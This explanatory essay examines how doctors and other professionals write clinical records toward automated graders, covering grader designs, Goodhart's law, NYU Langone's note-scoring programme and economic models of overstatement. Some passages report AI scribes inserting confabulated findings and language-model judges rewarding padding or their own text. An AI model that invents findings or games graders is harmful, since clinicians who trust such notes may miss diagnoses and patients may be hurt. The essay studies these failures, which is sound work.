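# Professionals writing to satisfy automated graders instead of recording what happened

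## What professional records are for, and what changes when software grades them

Doctors, therapists, bank staff and many other professionals write accounts of their work, such as visit notes, session notes and case reports. Supervisors, insurers and auditors have long checked some of these records, and software now does a growing share of the checking. An automated grader is a program that scores a record, flags gaps in it or uses it to decide on payment. Its output can affect a writer's pay, an employer's revenue or the result of an audit, so writers learn what it rewards and adjust their records. Some of these changes make records more complete and others make them false, and both kinds can raise the score.

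In an invented but ordinary case, a family doctor sees a woman of 68 with type 2 diabetes, who mentions that her feet tingle. Afterwards the doctor types a short note: diabetes stable, tingling in both feet, same medication, return in three months. The software marks the note incomplete because it finds no foot examination and no statement of whether the diabetes has caused complications. The doctor adds "Reduced sensation in both feet, consistent with diabetic nerve damage," and the flag disappears.

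A later reader who has only the note cannot tell from that sentence whether the doctor had examined the patient's feet and forgotten to write it down, went back to examine them because of the flag, or whether nobody looked at them at all. Software that has only the note cannot distinguish these cases either.

### One note, several readers

The people who use a note want different things from it. The doctor who rereads it in three months may need only five words. A colleague who takes over the patient needs to know why the doctor suspects nerve damage and what else could explain the tingling. The insurer wants grounds for the bill. A court may want evidence of careful practice, and a researcher wants the same items in the same form for every patient.

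The doctor has only a few minutes to satisfy these competing wants. An insurer may delay or refuse payment if a note is incomplete or a diagnosis lacks detail, according to *Transcript-Cited GenAI Payment Model for Care Coordination Environmental Scan* (2026), a review by ASPE, a policy office of the US health department. The review also reports that more than half of clinical text duplicates earlier text about the same patient. Copying is an easy way to make a note look thorough, but the next doctor has to dig through the repeated text.

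In *AI medical notes are losing the patient story* (2026), the dermatologist Paul Vance argues that the balance among these readers has shifted. He says doctors once wrote notes for other doctors, then began writing for payers in response to insurers' audits and denials. Now, he says, algorithms read many of the notes, and clinicians use AI to produce text that will satisfy them. This is an opinion from practice, and Vance offers no measurements. He may well be right about how notes are written now, but his account is too kind to the notes doctors wrote in the past.

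### Garfinkel's clinic

In the 1960s the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel, working with Egon Bittner, studied how a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose which applicants to treat. Garfinkel's *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (2000), the German translation of an essay from 1967, describes the research team's trouble using the clinic's files. The team had expected closely supervised coders to simply pull out the facts, but it ended up using sociology graduates and letting them infer what the files left out.

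Even so, the 661 cases had large gaps. Coders found the patient's sex in nearly every file and could read the age directly in 91%, but education was missing from 61% and occupation from 56%. Oddly for a psychiatric clinic, coders could read off which clinician had taken part in the intake interview in 99.7% of cases, but the patient's mental state in only 22%.

Garfinkel thought carelessness was the least interesting explanation for gaps in clinic records. Much the same gaps appeared in clinic after clinic and persisted despite attempts to fix them. He called them "normal, natural troubles", meaning that they arise because staff follow the clinic's own rules for getting the day's work done. Some information is missing because it takes time to collect. A nurse can note a patient's sex and approximate age at a glance, but a career history takes much longer. Staff also leave things out as a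 precaution, since they cannot know who will read the file later, or why, and they know that candour can hurt their careers. Garfinkel also saw that when managers rank reporting above other work, staff may quietly protect the other work in ways that keep the managers misinformed.

The essay's central distinction is between two ways to read a file. In an actuarial reading, the file is like a lender's record of instalment payments, with fixed terms and rules, so that anyone who knows the rules gets the same answer. In a contractual reading, it is a stock of fragments from which a clinician could later show, if asked, that clinic and patient had dealt with each other properly. ("Contract" here means the understood terms of treatment, whether or not anyone signed them.) The files were dismal as actuarial records, but they made sense as contractual ones to a reader who knew the people involved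 and how the clinic worked.

The counts of missing items are good evidence about one clinic. The contractual reading is an interpretation that Garfinkel does not test, but it fits the odd pattern, because someone in a dispute would need the name of the responsible clinician.

A grader, whether it runs on fixed rules, statistics or a language model, is close to Garfinkel's actuarial reader because it applies the same standard to every file and has none of the staff's shared history with the patient. Garfinkel saw a version of the problem with paper forms. A form gives staff categories for describing events, but it also sets a rule for what counts as proper reporting. When a yes-or-no question fits a case badly, a clinician who answers it as instructed distorts the case while trying to be helpful, without any dishonesty.

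For these reasons, the older notes are a poor baseline for accuracy. Anyone who claims that grading has damaged records has to compare them with records that were already incomplete and whose writers were already writing partly with later scrutiny in mind.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Software that reads notes can detect only signs that tend to go with good care, such as a documented examination or a specific diagnosis, because it cannot observe the care itself. Two laws from the 1970s concern what happens to such signs once rewards depend on them.

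The economist Charles Goodhart stated the first in 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money with the most stable relation to national income in cash terms. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets. Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a blog, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and points readers to his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) for the wording.

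This can happen even when the regularity is real. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that such a regularity can still depend heavily on the institutions of the period when people collected the data. Careful doctors may well have written more detailed notes in years when nobody paid for detail. Once an insurer pays for it, careless doctors have a reason to write detailed notes too, so detailed notes are no longer a sign of a careful doctor.

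The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the popular version of Goodhart's law in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own claim was weaker, since he described a tendency, which allows a measure to lose only part of its value. Strathern's version also leaves out his point that the authorities who set a target often want to show success themselves, and may not intervene when they see people manipulating the result. A hospital that has bought a grader and gets paid more as the scores rise is in much the same position.

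Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, comes from the evaluation of social programmes. It holds that the more people use a number for social decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell's examples included police departments under pressure over the share of crimes they solved. Some failed to record complaints, which corrupted the statistic. Some also distorted sentencing by going along with deals in which a burglar got a lighter sentence for confessing to more unsolved burglaries. The researcher who described the practice believed that many of those confessions were false.

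That second half also applies to medicine, where Vance worries that doctors will order tests because an algorithm checks for them. The resulting note could be entirely accurate, but the patient would have had a test she did not need.

### Four reasons a score can rise

Suppose the family doctor's clinic installs its grader and the average score rises over a year. The rise could have at least four causes, and any of them could have produced the sentence about reduced sensation.

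One is better work, where the record changes because the care has changed. The flag reminds the doctor to check, so the doctor calls the patient back and tests her feet with a nylon filament. The test reveals a loss of feeling that nobody knew about, and the patient leaves with advice on foot care that may spare her an ulcer.

Another is fuller recording. The doctor did the test during the visit but, not needing a reminder, left it out of the note. The added sentence is true and relevant, and it will help the next doctor, though it made no difference to the woman's care that day. Fuller recording can, however, mislead anyone who counts cases. If thousands of doctors start writing down what they used to leave out, diabetic nerve damage will seem to become more common even though only the notes have changed.

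Relabelling borderline cases is harder to judge. Suppose the doctor did the test and the result was doubtful. The tingling could come from the diabetes or from a shortage of vitamin B12, which the common diabetes drug metformin can cause. A year earlier the doctor would have written "tingling, cause unclear". The grader flags that phrase but accepts a diagnosis, so the doctor writes the diagnosis. Two honest doctors could disagree about this patient, and no single note like this is plainly false. The problem is visible only across many notes, when nearly all the doubtful cases are recorded in the way that scores better.

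The doctor may also have invented the finding. Nobody examined the feet, but the doctor wrote the sentence to clear the flag or clicked to accept wording that a tool had proposed. This can do direct harm, because a colleague who trusts the finding may never look for the vitamin deficiency.

Fuller recording, relabelling and invention can all produce drift, a change in records caused by what the grader rewards even though the events stay the same. Only relabelling and invention are gaming, because fuller recording makes the record more accurate. The three can mix, sometimes within one note, and a rising average doesn't show how much each contributed. Separating them takes evidence from outside the note, such as a repeat examination or a recording of the visit, which may not exist. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, points out that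 some AI note-taking tools may not store recordings or transcripts, which makes independent checks harder.

### Terms from American medical billing

In American medicine a few words in a note can change a payment, and the rules that connect the two have their own vocabulary.

A diagnosis code is a standard code for a patient's condition. In the American code set, E11.9 stands for type 2 diabetes without complications, and E11.42 for type 2 diabetes with damage to multiple nerves. The added sentence could move the woman from one code to the other. Traditionally, according to GAO, medical coders read the record after the visit and assign codes for the diagnoses and services. Software that suggests codes to them is already widely used, and newer tools may assign codes without a human coder. When a diagnosis is unclear, a coder or a program may send the clinician a query, a message asking for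 a clarification or a change. The clinician may answer with an addendum, a dated addition to the note made after the visit.

The price of an office visit depends on its level. For returning patients, levels run from 1, a brief contact that may not need a doctor, to 5, a visit that involves very complex decisions or takes a lot of the clinician's time. New patients start at level 2. Since 2021, the level has depended on either the complexity of the medical decisions or the total time spent that day.

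Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, groups hospital stays by diagnoses and procedures and pays a largely fixed sum for each stay according to its group. Many groups have severity tiers: a basic one, a higher one for patients with a complication or an additional illness, and a still higher one for a major complication. One extra diagnosis in the record can move a stay up a tier.

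Under risk adjustment, Medicare pays the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans a larger monthly amount for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. This reduces the plans' incentive to avoid sick people, but it also means they gain from every qualifying diagnosis that a clinician records. The count restarts each year, so clinicians have to record a lifelong illness annually. Coding intensity is how severe or complex patients and visits look in the codes, whatever the reason. Upcoding is the narrower and often illegal practice of billing for a more severe condition or a more complex service than the facts support.

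An AI scribe is software that listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note. According to ASPE, it uses speech recognition to turn the conversation into text and a language program to arrange that text as a note, which the clinician must check. Some scribes also suggest diagnosis and billing codes, so the same program can help write the record and determine what is billed. GAO cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% to 28% between 2024 and 2026.

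AI developers also use graded records. They train AI scribes on transcripts of past visits paired with clinicians' notes, according to ASPE, so a habit that clinicians picked up from a grader can pass into the next tool. Developers also use diagnosis codes as labels, the answers that a medical prediction model is trained on or tested against. If the woman's file carries the code E11.42, such a model will ordinarily treat her as a patient with diabetic nerve damage, whether or not anyone examined her feet.

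## How automated graders score a record

The family doctor's sentence about reduced sensation cleared the flag because it matched one of the software's rules. Another grader might have treated it differently. Four designs are in use: a checklist of fixed rules, a regression on features of the text, a classifier that learns from human ratings, and a language model that works from written criteria. All four normally receive no information about the visit except the finished text.

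### Fixed rules and weighted features

A checklist program searches the note, and sometimes the form fields around it, for required items such as a heading, a blood pressure reading or one of several listed phrases. It adds up what it finds and returns a total or a flag. Anyone can read the rules, and the same note always gets the same score. The typical mistake is to credit a phrase regardless of its meaning in the sentence. For example, a crude rule that searches for "foot examination" will accept "foot examination not done".

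Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, built a less crude version for admission notes by trainee doctors in New York and Cincinnati. It grades the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A language program marks every diagnosis in the note and any words that rank one above another, and a fixed rule then sets the grade. A note with fewer than two different diagnoses gets 0, a note with two diagnoses and an explicit ranking gets 2, and any other note gets 1.

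The team compared these grades with clinicians' grades using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops with both false alarms and misses. The rule scored between 0.74 and 0.80 on Cincinnati notes from 2023, and in earlier tests there it had outperformed a language model with 345 million parameters. But the rule only counts, so a doctor can satisfy it by adding a second diagnosis and the words "less likely", even if the second diagnosis makes no sense.

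A regression grader turns the note into numbers before it scores anything. The numbers might be the word count, the count of distinct medical terms and the count of linking words such as "because". The program multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's are the features, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. Developers find the weights by fitting the formula to notes that people have already graded. If the grade is either high or low, logistic regression converts the sum into a probability. If "because" has a weight of 0.4 in such a model, each extra "because" multiplies the odds of a high grade by about 1.5, whatever follows the word.

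Schaye and colleagues' earlier grader used logistic regression and cTAKES, a program that picks out medical terms, to sort notes into high and low quality. The essay-scoring program e-rater also weighs features of the text. Goodhart's law applies to scoring by text features, because a writer can add linking words without the reasoning that used to go with them.

### Learning from human ratings

A trained classifier starts as a neural network that learns general patterns from a large body of text. Developers then adjust the network until its output matches the grades that people gave to a sample of notes, but nobody chooses which features it uses. The classifier returns a category, usually with a probability.

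For the New York notes, Schaye and colleagues took NYUTron, a model already trained on 7.25 million clinical notes, and trained it further on 700 that clinicians had graded. They measured how often it ranks a random note from the target category above a random note from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On notes from 2023, it scored 0.87 for the lowest grade of differential diagnosis and 0.89 for the highest. The model for the middle grade scored only 0.57 on the older notes, so the team gave that grade to any note that the models for the lowest and highest grades had not picked out. NYUTron does not give doctors a reason for a low grade.

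A model trained on raters' scores learns to reproduce their opinions. For *The Application of Projection Word Embeddings on Medical Records Scoring System*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2021) had physicians in Taiwan score 227,689 hospital records from 0 to 10 and trained models to predict the scores. The better model missed the physician's score by 0.84 points on average, and a statistical adjustment lowered the smallest average error to 0.66. The adjusted model agrees more closely with the physicians, but if the physicians believed a false statement in a record, the model has learned to reward it.

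Speed gives hospitals a good reason to use automated graders. At Salford Royal Hospital in England, clinicians assessed about 47 discharge summaries a month, taking more than eight minutes on each. In *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, Hudson, James and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 1,876 of those assessments to recognise entries that clinicians had rated "perfect". The model then processed 107,000 summaries in about 14 minutes. The larger sample also showed that an apparent dip in quality at the end of 2019 was due to chance variation in the small clinician-assessed sample.

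The model did very well on instructions for the family doctor (0.96 on the same ranking measure) and badly on medication changes (0.67), where a mistake could easily hurt someone. Clinicians had rated 90% of the medication entries perfect, so the model had few bad ones to learn from. Its 85% accuracy on that field is also lower than the 90% it would get by always answering "perfect" on a sample with the same mix. Hudson and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall as writing habits change, and they recommend regular manual checks. Feedback from the grader could itself change those habits.

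### Language-model judges

A language-model judge needs no graded examples. Its operator gives a general-purpose model the note and a set of written criteria, and the model writes a grade, usually with an explanation. Unlike a simple checklist, it can recognise a foot examination described in unusual wording and detect that the plan contradicts the history.

*From Feedback to Checklists* (2025) describes a way to derive grading criteria from the comments of doctors who use an AI scribe, with data from more than 21,000 visits. This ties the grade to what working doctors like and dislike in a note, but doctors can only complain about invented findings that they notice.

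### One note under two graders

Suppose the woman with diabetes returns and an observer sits in on the visit. The doctor touches ten points on each of her feet with a nylon filament, and she feels it at six points on each foot. The doctor does not check the pulses in her feet. The first version of the note reads: "Type 2 diabetes, stable. Tingling in both feet for five months. Continue metformin. Return in three months."

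A checklist gives one point for each of six items: a diagnosis, a symptom with its duration, a foot examination (identified by the word "filament" or "pulses"), a medicine, a follow-up date and counselling (identified by the word "discussed"). The note gets 4 out of 6. A language-model judge marks the same note from 1 to 5 on each of completeness, reasoning, consistency and concision, and gives it 14 out of 20. The checklist scores below follow from the rules. The judge's scores are invented examples of what a careful model might reasonably give when the doctor adds one sentence to the first version.

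| Added sentence | What happened | Checklist (of 6) | Judge (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4 | 14 |
| "Filament felt at 6 of 10 points on each foot." | True | 5 | 16 |
| "Plan discussed at length, all questions answered." | Stock phrase that appears in every note | 5 | 13 |
| "Foot pulses strong on both sides." | False: the doctor did not check | 5 | 16 |
| "No symptoms in either foot." | False, and the note contradicts it | 4 | 11 |

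The checklist gives the true finding, the stock phrase and the invented pulses an extra point each. The judge does better, taking a mark off for padding and catching the last sentence because the note also mentions tingling. But it scores the invented pulses the same as the real filament test, because both are plausible, relevant and consistent with the rest of the note. A more capable model would have the same difficulty, since nothing in the text shows which of the two exams was done. A regression that counts medical terms would probably reward both findings too, as would a classifier trained on ratings from people who had only read notes.

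*BabelJudge* (2026) describes an automated way to test judges with damaged text. Its program changes numbers at random, deletes names, or repeats sentences to make the text longer and strictly worse. The testers know which version is better because they have the original. A clinic has no such original unless it keeps a recording of the visit.

A total score can hide a loss of accuracy even when the grader detects it. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026) compared 18 pairs of notes, one by a clinician and one by an AI scribe, for the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher overall, 37.06 against 34.6 out of 40, mainly because they were better organised and more thorough. They scored slightly lower on the item for truth and freedom from error, 4.67 against 4.83 out of 5. With so few pairs, that difference could be chance, but a hospital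 that tracked only the total would not see it.

### What language-model judges over-reward

The careful judge in the table penalised padding, but real judges vary. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured how judges respond to answers expanded with filler, with positive scores indicating a preference for the longer version. Gemini Pro, Flash and Llama models scored between +0.24 and +0.44, GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. When the longer answer was more complete, all of them chose it at least 88% of the time.

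*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a much smaller bias towards length. Across 21 judges, it stayed below 0.011 on MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots. The paper concludes that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over two generations of models, but cautions that it used only one rubric and one way of measuring. The two papers define the bias differently, so their numbers can't be compared directly. A hospital would learn more by padding some of its own notes and scoring them with its own judge.

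Length is only one surface feature that might affect a judge's score. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests seven, including citation markers, notes that lend an answer prestige, and changes of sentiment. Five of the seven leave the original prose unchanged, so a change in score cannot come from better writing. Six computer science graduate students compared 500 pairs of answers to check that the edits to length and sentiment had not made the answers worse. A medical version of the test could add "in line with current guidelines" to a note that contains no new finding. It could also replace "possible nerve damage" with "nerve damage", but that changes the claim as well as the tone, so a change in score would be harder to interpret.

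Judges may also favour text like their own, which matters when the same model drafts a note and grades it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the effect even when judges worked from specific criteria. One explanation might be that judges prefer text they find predictable, so the study compared only the outputs that each judge found most predictable. The favouritism ratio, where 1 means none, was still 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews further work in which judges favoured models from the same family or models that behave like them, so switching to another model from the same family may not remove the problem.

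Some apparent self-preference is error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that gets a hard question wrong may also miss the mistake when judging its own answer. The paper therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from an equally capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference. Using a different correction, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that a raw preference disappeared after it excluded two judges that gave inflated ratings and adjusted for real differences in quality.

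The case against automated judges is therefore weaker than it looked a few years ago. Some still reward padding and some favour their own text, but the effects depend on the model and the task, and the only health figure cited here is tiny. Most of these tests used chatbot answers or code, so they are weak evidence of how much the same tricks could raise a clinical note's score.

### Where the score enters the work

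A score that appears before the doctor signs the note can still change the visit. The randomised trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) compared clinicians who received live alerts from a language model with clinicians who worked without them. Experts then reviewed 2,000 visits. With the alerts, the odds of a comprehensive note were 1.68 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high. This is better evidence than a rise in a program's own score, because people did the rating. But they rated documentation, and an appropriate diagnosis in a note does not guarantee that the patient was better off.

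A dashboard usually reaches managers after the patient has gone home. By then the doctor can no longer examine her feet, and can only write a different note or do something different next time. If the employer ties a bonus to the dashboard, the score also affects the doctor's income. Each note matters more when an insurer's payment software checks it, because one missing phrase may delay payment of the bill.

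How accurate a grader must be depends on which of these uses it serves. Schaye and colleagues argue that their models are good enough for low-stakes feedback to trainees, but say that high-stakes assessment would require greater accuracy. A hospital can easily ignore that limit, because it can move a score from a training dashboard to a bonus scheme without changing the software.

### The NYU Langone programme

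NYU Langone Health, a large hospital system in New York, has used machine learning to grade its doctors' notes since 2021. It was responding to the length of American clinical notes, which are on average four times as long as those in other countries. The excess makes it harder for colleagues to find the diagnosis.

The grading arrived alongside a redesign of the notes. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* (Feldman, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) describes templates that went live in general internal medicine in March 2021. The templates stopped most raw data from flowing into the note and linked to it instead. They prompted doctors to write a synthesis and displayed tips that disappeared when the doctor published the note. One tip reminded doctors to plan antibiotics for patients about to leave hospital on intravenous treatment. The templates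 also had a section headed "Discharge Milestones & Contingency Planning".

Within three months, doctors were writing 67% of inpatient general medicine notes with the templates, and notes were between a third and almost a half shorter. Feldman and colleagues left the effect on note quality and patients to further research.

The graders look for five qualities, which the hospital calls the 5 Cs. Aphinyanaphongs (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, a talk by an NYU physician and data scientist, gives the question behind each:

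- **Complete:** does the note contain an appropriate history, examination and plan?
- **Concise:** does it contain only pertinent information?
- **Clinical assessment and reasoning:** does it list the possible diagnoses, or commit to a clear one and describe how the patient is progressing?
- **Contingency planning:** does it name the milestone that would change treatment or allow the patient to go home?
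- **Correct:** is it "internally consistent" and free of critical deficiencies?

A reader can answer most of these questions from the text alone, including the part of the last one about consistency. The invented foot pulses would probably pass as correct. According to Aphinyanaphongs, the system now scores about 5,400 notes a day for a dashboard that unit directors use, work that would otherwise take clinicians about 10,000 hours a year.

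*Increasing Feedback on Residents’ Clinical Reasoning Documentation Using Machine Learning* (Schaye, Kudlowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes an early trial in which 12 trainee doctors were shown a dashboard of their machine grades between April and June 2021. The share of high-quality notes did not change significantly. Trainees who opened the dashboard more often tended to improve more, but this is weak evidence because the group was small and the trainees chose how often to look. The trial also measured note quality with the same automated grader that produced the feedback.

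The trainees' written plans are more revealing. One trainee promised to "always include at least one alternative diagnosis with at least two data points". That trainee could be learning to think more widely or learning what the grader counts, and the grader would give credit in either case.

NYU Langone Health's *Artificial Intelligence Feedback on Physician Notes Improves Patient Care* (2024) describes much larger gains in a case study that the hospital published in *NEJM Catalyst* in April 2024. The hospital gave feedback to its leaders and to individual clinicians in internal medicine, paediatrics, general surgery and intensive care. Clinical assessment and reasoning in the notes improved by up to 45%, and contingency planning by up to 34%. The share of admission and consultation notes that doctors wrote through standardized workflows rose from under 5% to the hospital's target of more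 than 75%.

The AI graders probably produced the figures for the first two gains, though NYU Langone Health does not state outright who measured them. Its account describes AI models that the informatics team had trained to track the 5 Cs on dashboards, and it presents the case study as a demonstration of AI-based measurement. "Up to" means that these are the best results among the specialties, and the account gives no starting levels for them.

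The workflow figure measures adoption, so it shows that doctors changed how they wrote. The hospital says the workflows "drove compliance with quality metrics". If the workflows included the 2021 templates or something similar, part of the gain in contingency planning may have come from a heading that prompted doctors to write about contingencies. That isn't necessarily gaming, because a doctor who has to name the milestone for discharge may plan the discharge better, and even one who had already planned it will leave a more useful note.

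The evidence that care improved is weaker than the announcement's title suggests. The published figures cover the contents of notes and the use of workflows, and other safety initiatives running at the same time could also have improved care. The gains are good evidence that the notes came to fit the graders' criteria more closely. Because the criteria are sensible, the notes probably did get better to some extent, but the figures don't show how much.

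A later NYU study by Kim, Gelfinbein and Gencerliler, in *Applied Clinical Informatics*, used 64 notes from December 2023 that the hospital's AI Audit Tool had marked as unlikely to contain contingency and discharge planning. GPT-4 and attending physicians each wrote feedback on the notes, and evaluators compared the two on a scale from −10, strongly favouring the physician, to +10, strongly favouring GPT-4. GPT-4 averaged +2.09 for usefulness and +1.27 for clarity, and was about level on impartiality at −0.20. These ratings suggest that GPT-4 can explain a low grade at least as well as a physician can. The study did not test whether people who received the feedback wrote better notes or gave better care.

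NYU researchers made truth an explicit criterion when they turned to AI drafts. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025) used a new standard of four Cs: complete, concise, cohesive and "confabulation-free" (free of invented content). Small, Austrian, O'Donnell and colleagues found that the AI drafts needed less editing than physicians' drafts and were at least as complete, concise and cohesive, but contained more confabulations. A grader that checked only the first three qualities would have missed the confabulations.

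One set of human grades provides indirect evidence about the programme, and it shows a decline, unlike the 2024 study. In their 2025 paper, Schaye and colleagues had clinicians grade two samples of NYU trainees' admission notes to build and test their models. The differential diagnosis earned the top grade in 62% of 700 notes from July 2020 to December 2021, but in only 35% of 155 notes from the second half of 2023. The share earning the top grade for explanation of reasoning fell from 53% to 40%. The team did not design the samples to compare years, and differences in patients, trainees or raters could account for the drop. The figures don't show that grading made notes worse, but they are a reason to doubt that human readers would have seen gains as large as the 2024 study reported.

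## Why people write toward the score, in theory and in experiments

Economists have studied for decades how people respond when they are rewarded for measurements they supply, as in the NYU Langone programme. Their models help to separate harmless responses from those that spoil the measurements. More recent experiments have looked at how people write and report when they expect a machine to judge them.

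### A small model of overstatement

Let t be the true value of whatever a record reports, such as the severity of an illness on a numerical scale, and let r be the value the doctor writes down. The employer rewards each point in the record with an amount b, which may be money or only a manager's approval. Overstatement also costs the writer something, in effort, unease or the risk of an audit. The model assumes that this cost grows with the square of the gap between r and t, so a slight exaggeration is nearly painless and a gross one is very unpleasant. The writer's payoff is:

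payoff = b·r − (r − t)²/(2g)

Here g is the writer's readiness to stretch. The larger it is, the cheaper the same exaggeration becomes.

Raising r slightly earns b per point and costs (r − t)/g per point. The writer gains by going higher until the two are equal, and solving b = (r − t)/g for r gives:

r = t + b·g

Anyone with a g above zero therefore overstates a little as soon as there is any reward, because the first step costs almost nothing.

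*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) applies a more general version of this model to search rankings, product reviews and school tests. In it, g can reflect skill, resources or how much a person wants the reward. So a doctor with a high g may be unscrupulous, but may also know the software well or need the bonus.

If every doctor has the same g, the overstatement does surprisingly little damage. Every record is too high by b·g, and anyone who knows that amount can subtract it. The trouble starts when g differs between writers. Suppose half the doctors are cautious, with a g of 0.5, and half are bold, with a g of 1.5. If g is unrelated to t, the variances add, so Var(r) = Var(t) + b²·Var(g), and the share of the variation in records that reflects the truth is:

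Var(t) / (Var(t) + b²·Var(g))

With these two groups, Var(g) is 0.25. Setting Var(t) to 1 gives the last column below. The middle columns show two patients, and the sicker one has the cautious doctor.

| Reward b | Cautious doctor's record (true value 5) | Bold doctor's record (true value 4) | Share reflecting the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 0.5 |

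At a reward of 2, the healthier patient looks sicker. Subtracting the average overstatement of 2 points leaves the two patients at 4 and 5, still in the wrong order. Half of the variation between records now comes from the doctors.

In the formula, noise grows with the square of the reward, so doubling the reward quadruples the noise. In Frankel and Kartik's version, making it half as hard for everyone to exaggerate is equivalent to doubling the reward, even if nobody's scruples have changed. A tool that offers ready-made wording for a more serious diagnosis could make exaggeration easier across a whole hospital at once.

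The assumption that g is unrelated to t may be wrong, since the two could be positively or negatively correlated. Frankel and Kartik suggest that well-prepared students also tend to have more help in studying for the test, while sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. With a reward of 2 and the same variances, a correlation of +0.5 between t and g raises the truthful share (the squared correlation between r and t) from 0.5 to 0.75, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 0.25. If t is the quality of care, and more careless doctors are also more willing to embellish their notes, a quality score will measure care much less accurately than it would if g and t were unrelated.

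A developer who notices the drift can refit the grader to newer notes, but writers then respond to the new weights. This cycle may settle, but the resulting rule still loses information as long as g varies. Frankel and Kartik therefore advise giving such data less weight than a statistician otherwise would.

Grading also harms readers who never asked for it. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that when the stakes rise, an action reveals more about a person's ability to game the system and less about what the person would have done anyway, and that showing the action to a new observer can leave existing observers with worse information. A doctor has little reason to exaggerate in a note that only the next doctor will read. Once an insurer bases payment on the same note, the note becomes less reliable for the next doctor.

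The model's predictions for medicine are too pessimistic because it starts from a truthful record, while the old clinic files were full of omissions. A reward that leads doctors to record more fully moves the record r closer to the truth t. Where doctors differ mainly in how much they leave out, a modest reward could make their records easier to compare.

### When the reward changes the work

The discussion so far has covered only changes to the record. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how a reward changes the work itself when a job has several parts and an employer can measure only some of them. They open with a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing so they could drill the basic skills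 in the exam. A footnote mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her geography classes to improve her rating.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model, the burden of a worker's effort depends only on the total attention given to all tasks. A bonus for one task therefore draws attention away from the others, so the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the bonus should be on any part that competes with it for time. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even when some of the work can be measured well. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this may explain why a freelance writer might earn by the word while a staff reporter on the same publication gets a salary.

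A bonus tied to the note's score gives a doctor with fifteen minutes per patient more reason to type but no more reason to listen. The doctor may listen less and type more, and every sentence in the improved note can still be true. A fixed salary avoids this if doctors write adequate notes without a bonus. Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies is to divide the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI scribe comes fairly close to this by taking over much of the typing, but someone still has to check the draft against the visit, and checking is also hard to measure.

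*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies the multitask argument to researchers who write for human and AI reviewers. They may polish whatever gets a paper accepted and skimp on difficult verification. The paper also cites a 2016 model by Smaldino and McElreath in which weak research methods spread because publication favours them, without deliberate misconduct. Writing toward the score could spread the same way in a hospital that promotes doctors with high note scores. With a reward of 2 in the example above, a high score is as much a sign of a high g as of a high t.

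Rewards can also produce the improvement the evaluator hoped for. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when this is possible, using the example of a course with a test and homework. In a simple version, an hour of study earns a student 2 points on each. An hour spent cheating on the test earns 3 points on the test only, and an hour spent copying homework earns 3 points on the homework only. If only the test counts, the student gains more by cheating on it than by studying. If both count equally, an hour of study earns 4 points and an hour of either kind of cheating earns 3, so the student studies.

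Balancing the weights doesn't always work. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, the student could replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same scores, and save 12 minutes. No weighting of the two grades could then make study the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such swaps are the only obstacle. If no other mix of activities can match the desired one on every measured feature with less effort, some weighted sum of the features will induce the desired mix. A more complicated formula doesn't help, because a weighted sum can induce any mix that some rule rewarding higher feature values can induce.

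This is discouraging for software that can check only the note. Suppose a foot examination takes three minutes and the sentence reporting it takes ten seconds to type. A doctor who does both spends 190 seconds, while one who only types the sentence spends 10 and produces the same text. If doctors cared only about the score, no choice of weights on the text could give them a reason to do the examination. Most doctors do examine feet, because they care about their patients or fear being caught, and the model leaves out both motives. But it suggests that grading text depends heavily on those motives, and that an employer who weakens them has little else to rely on.

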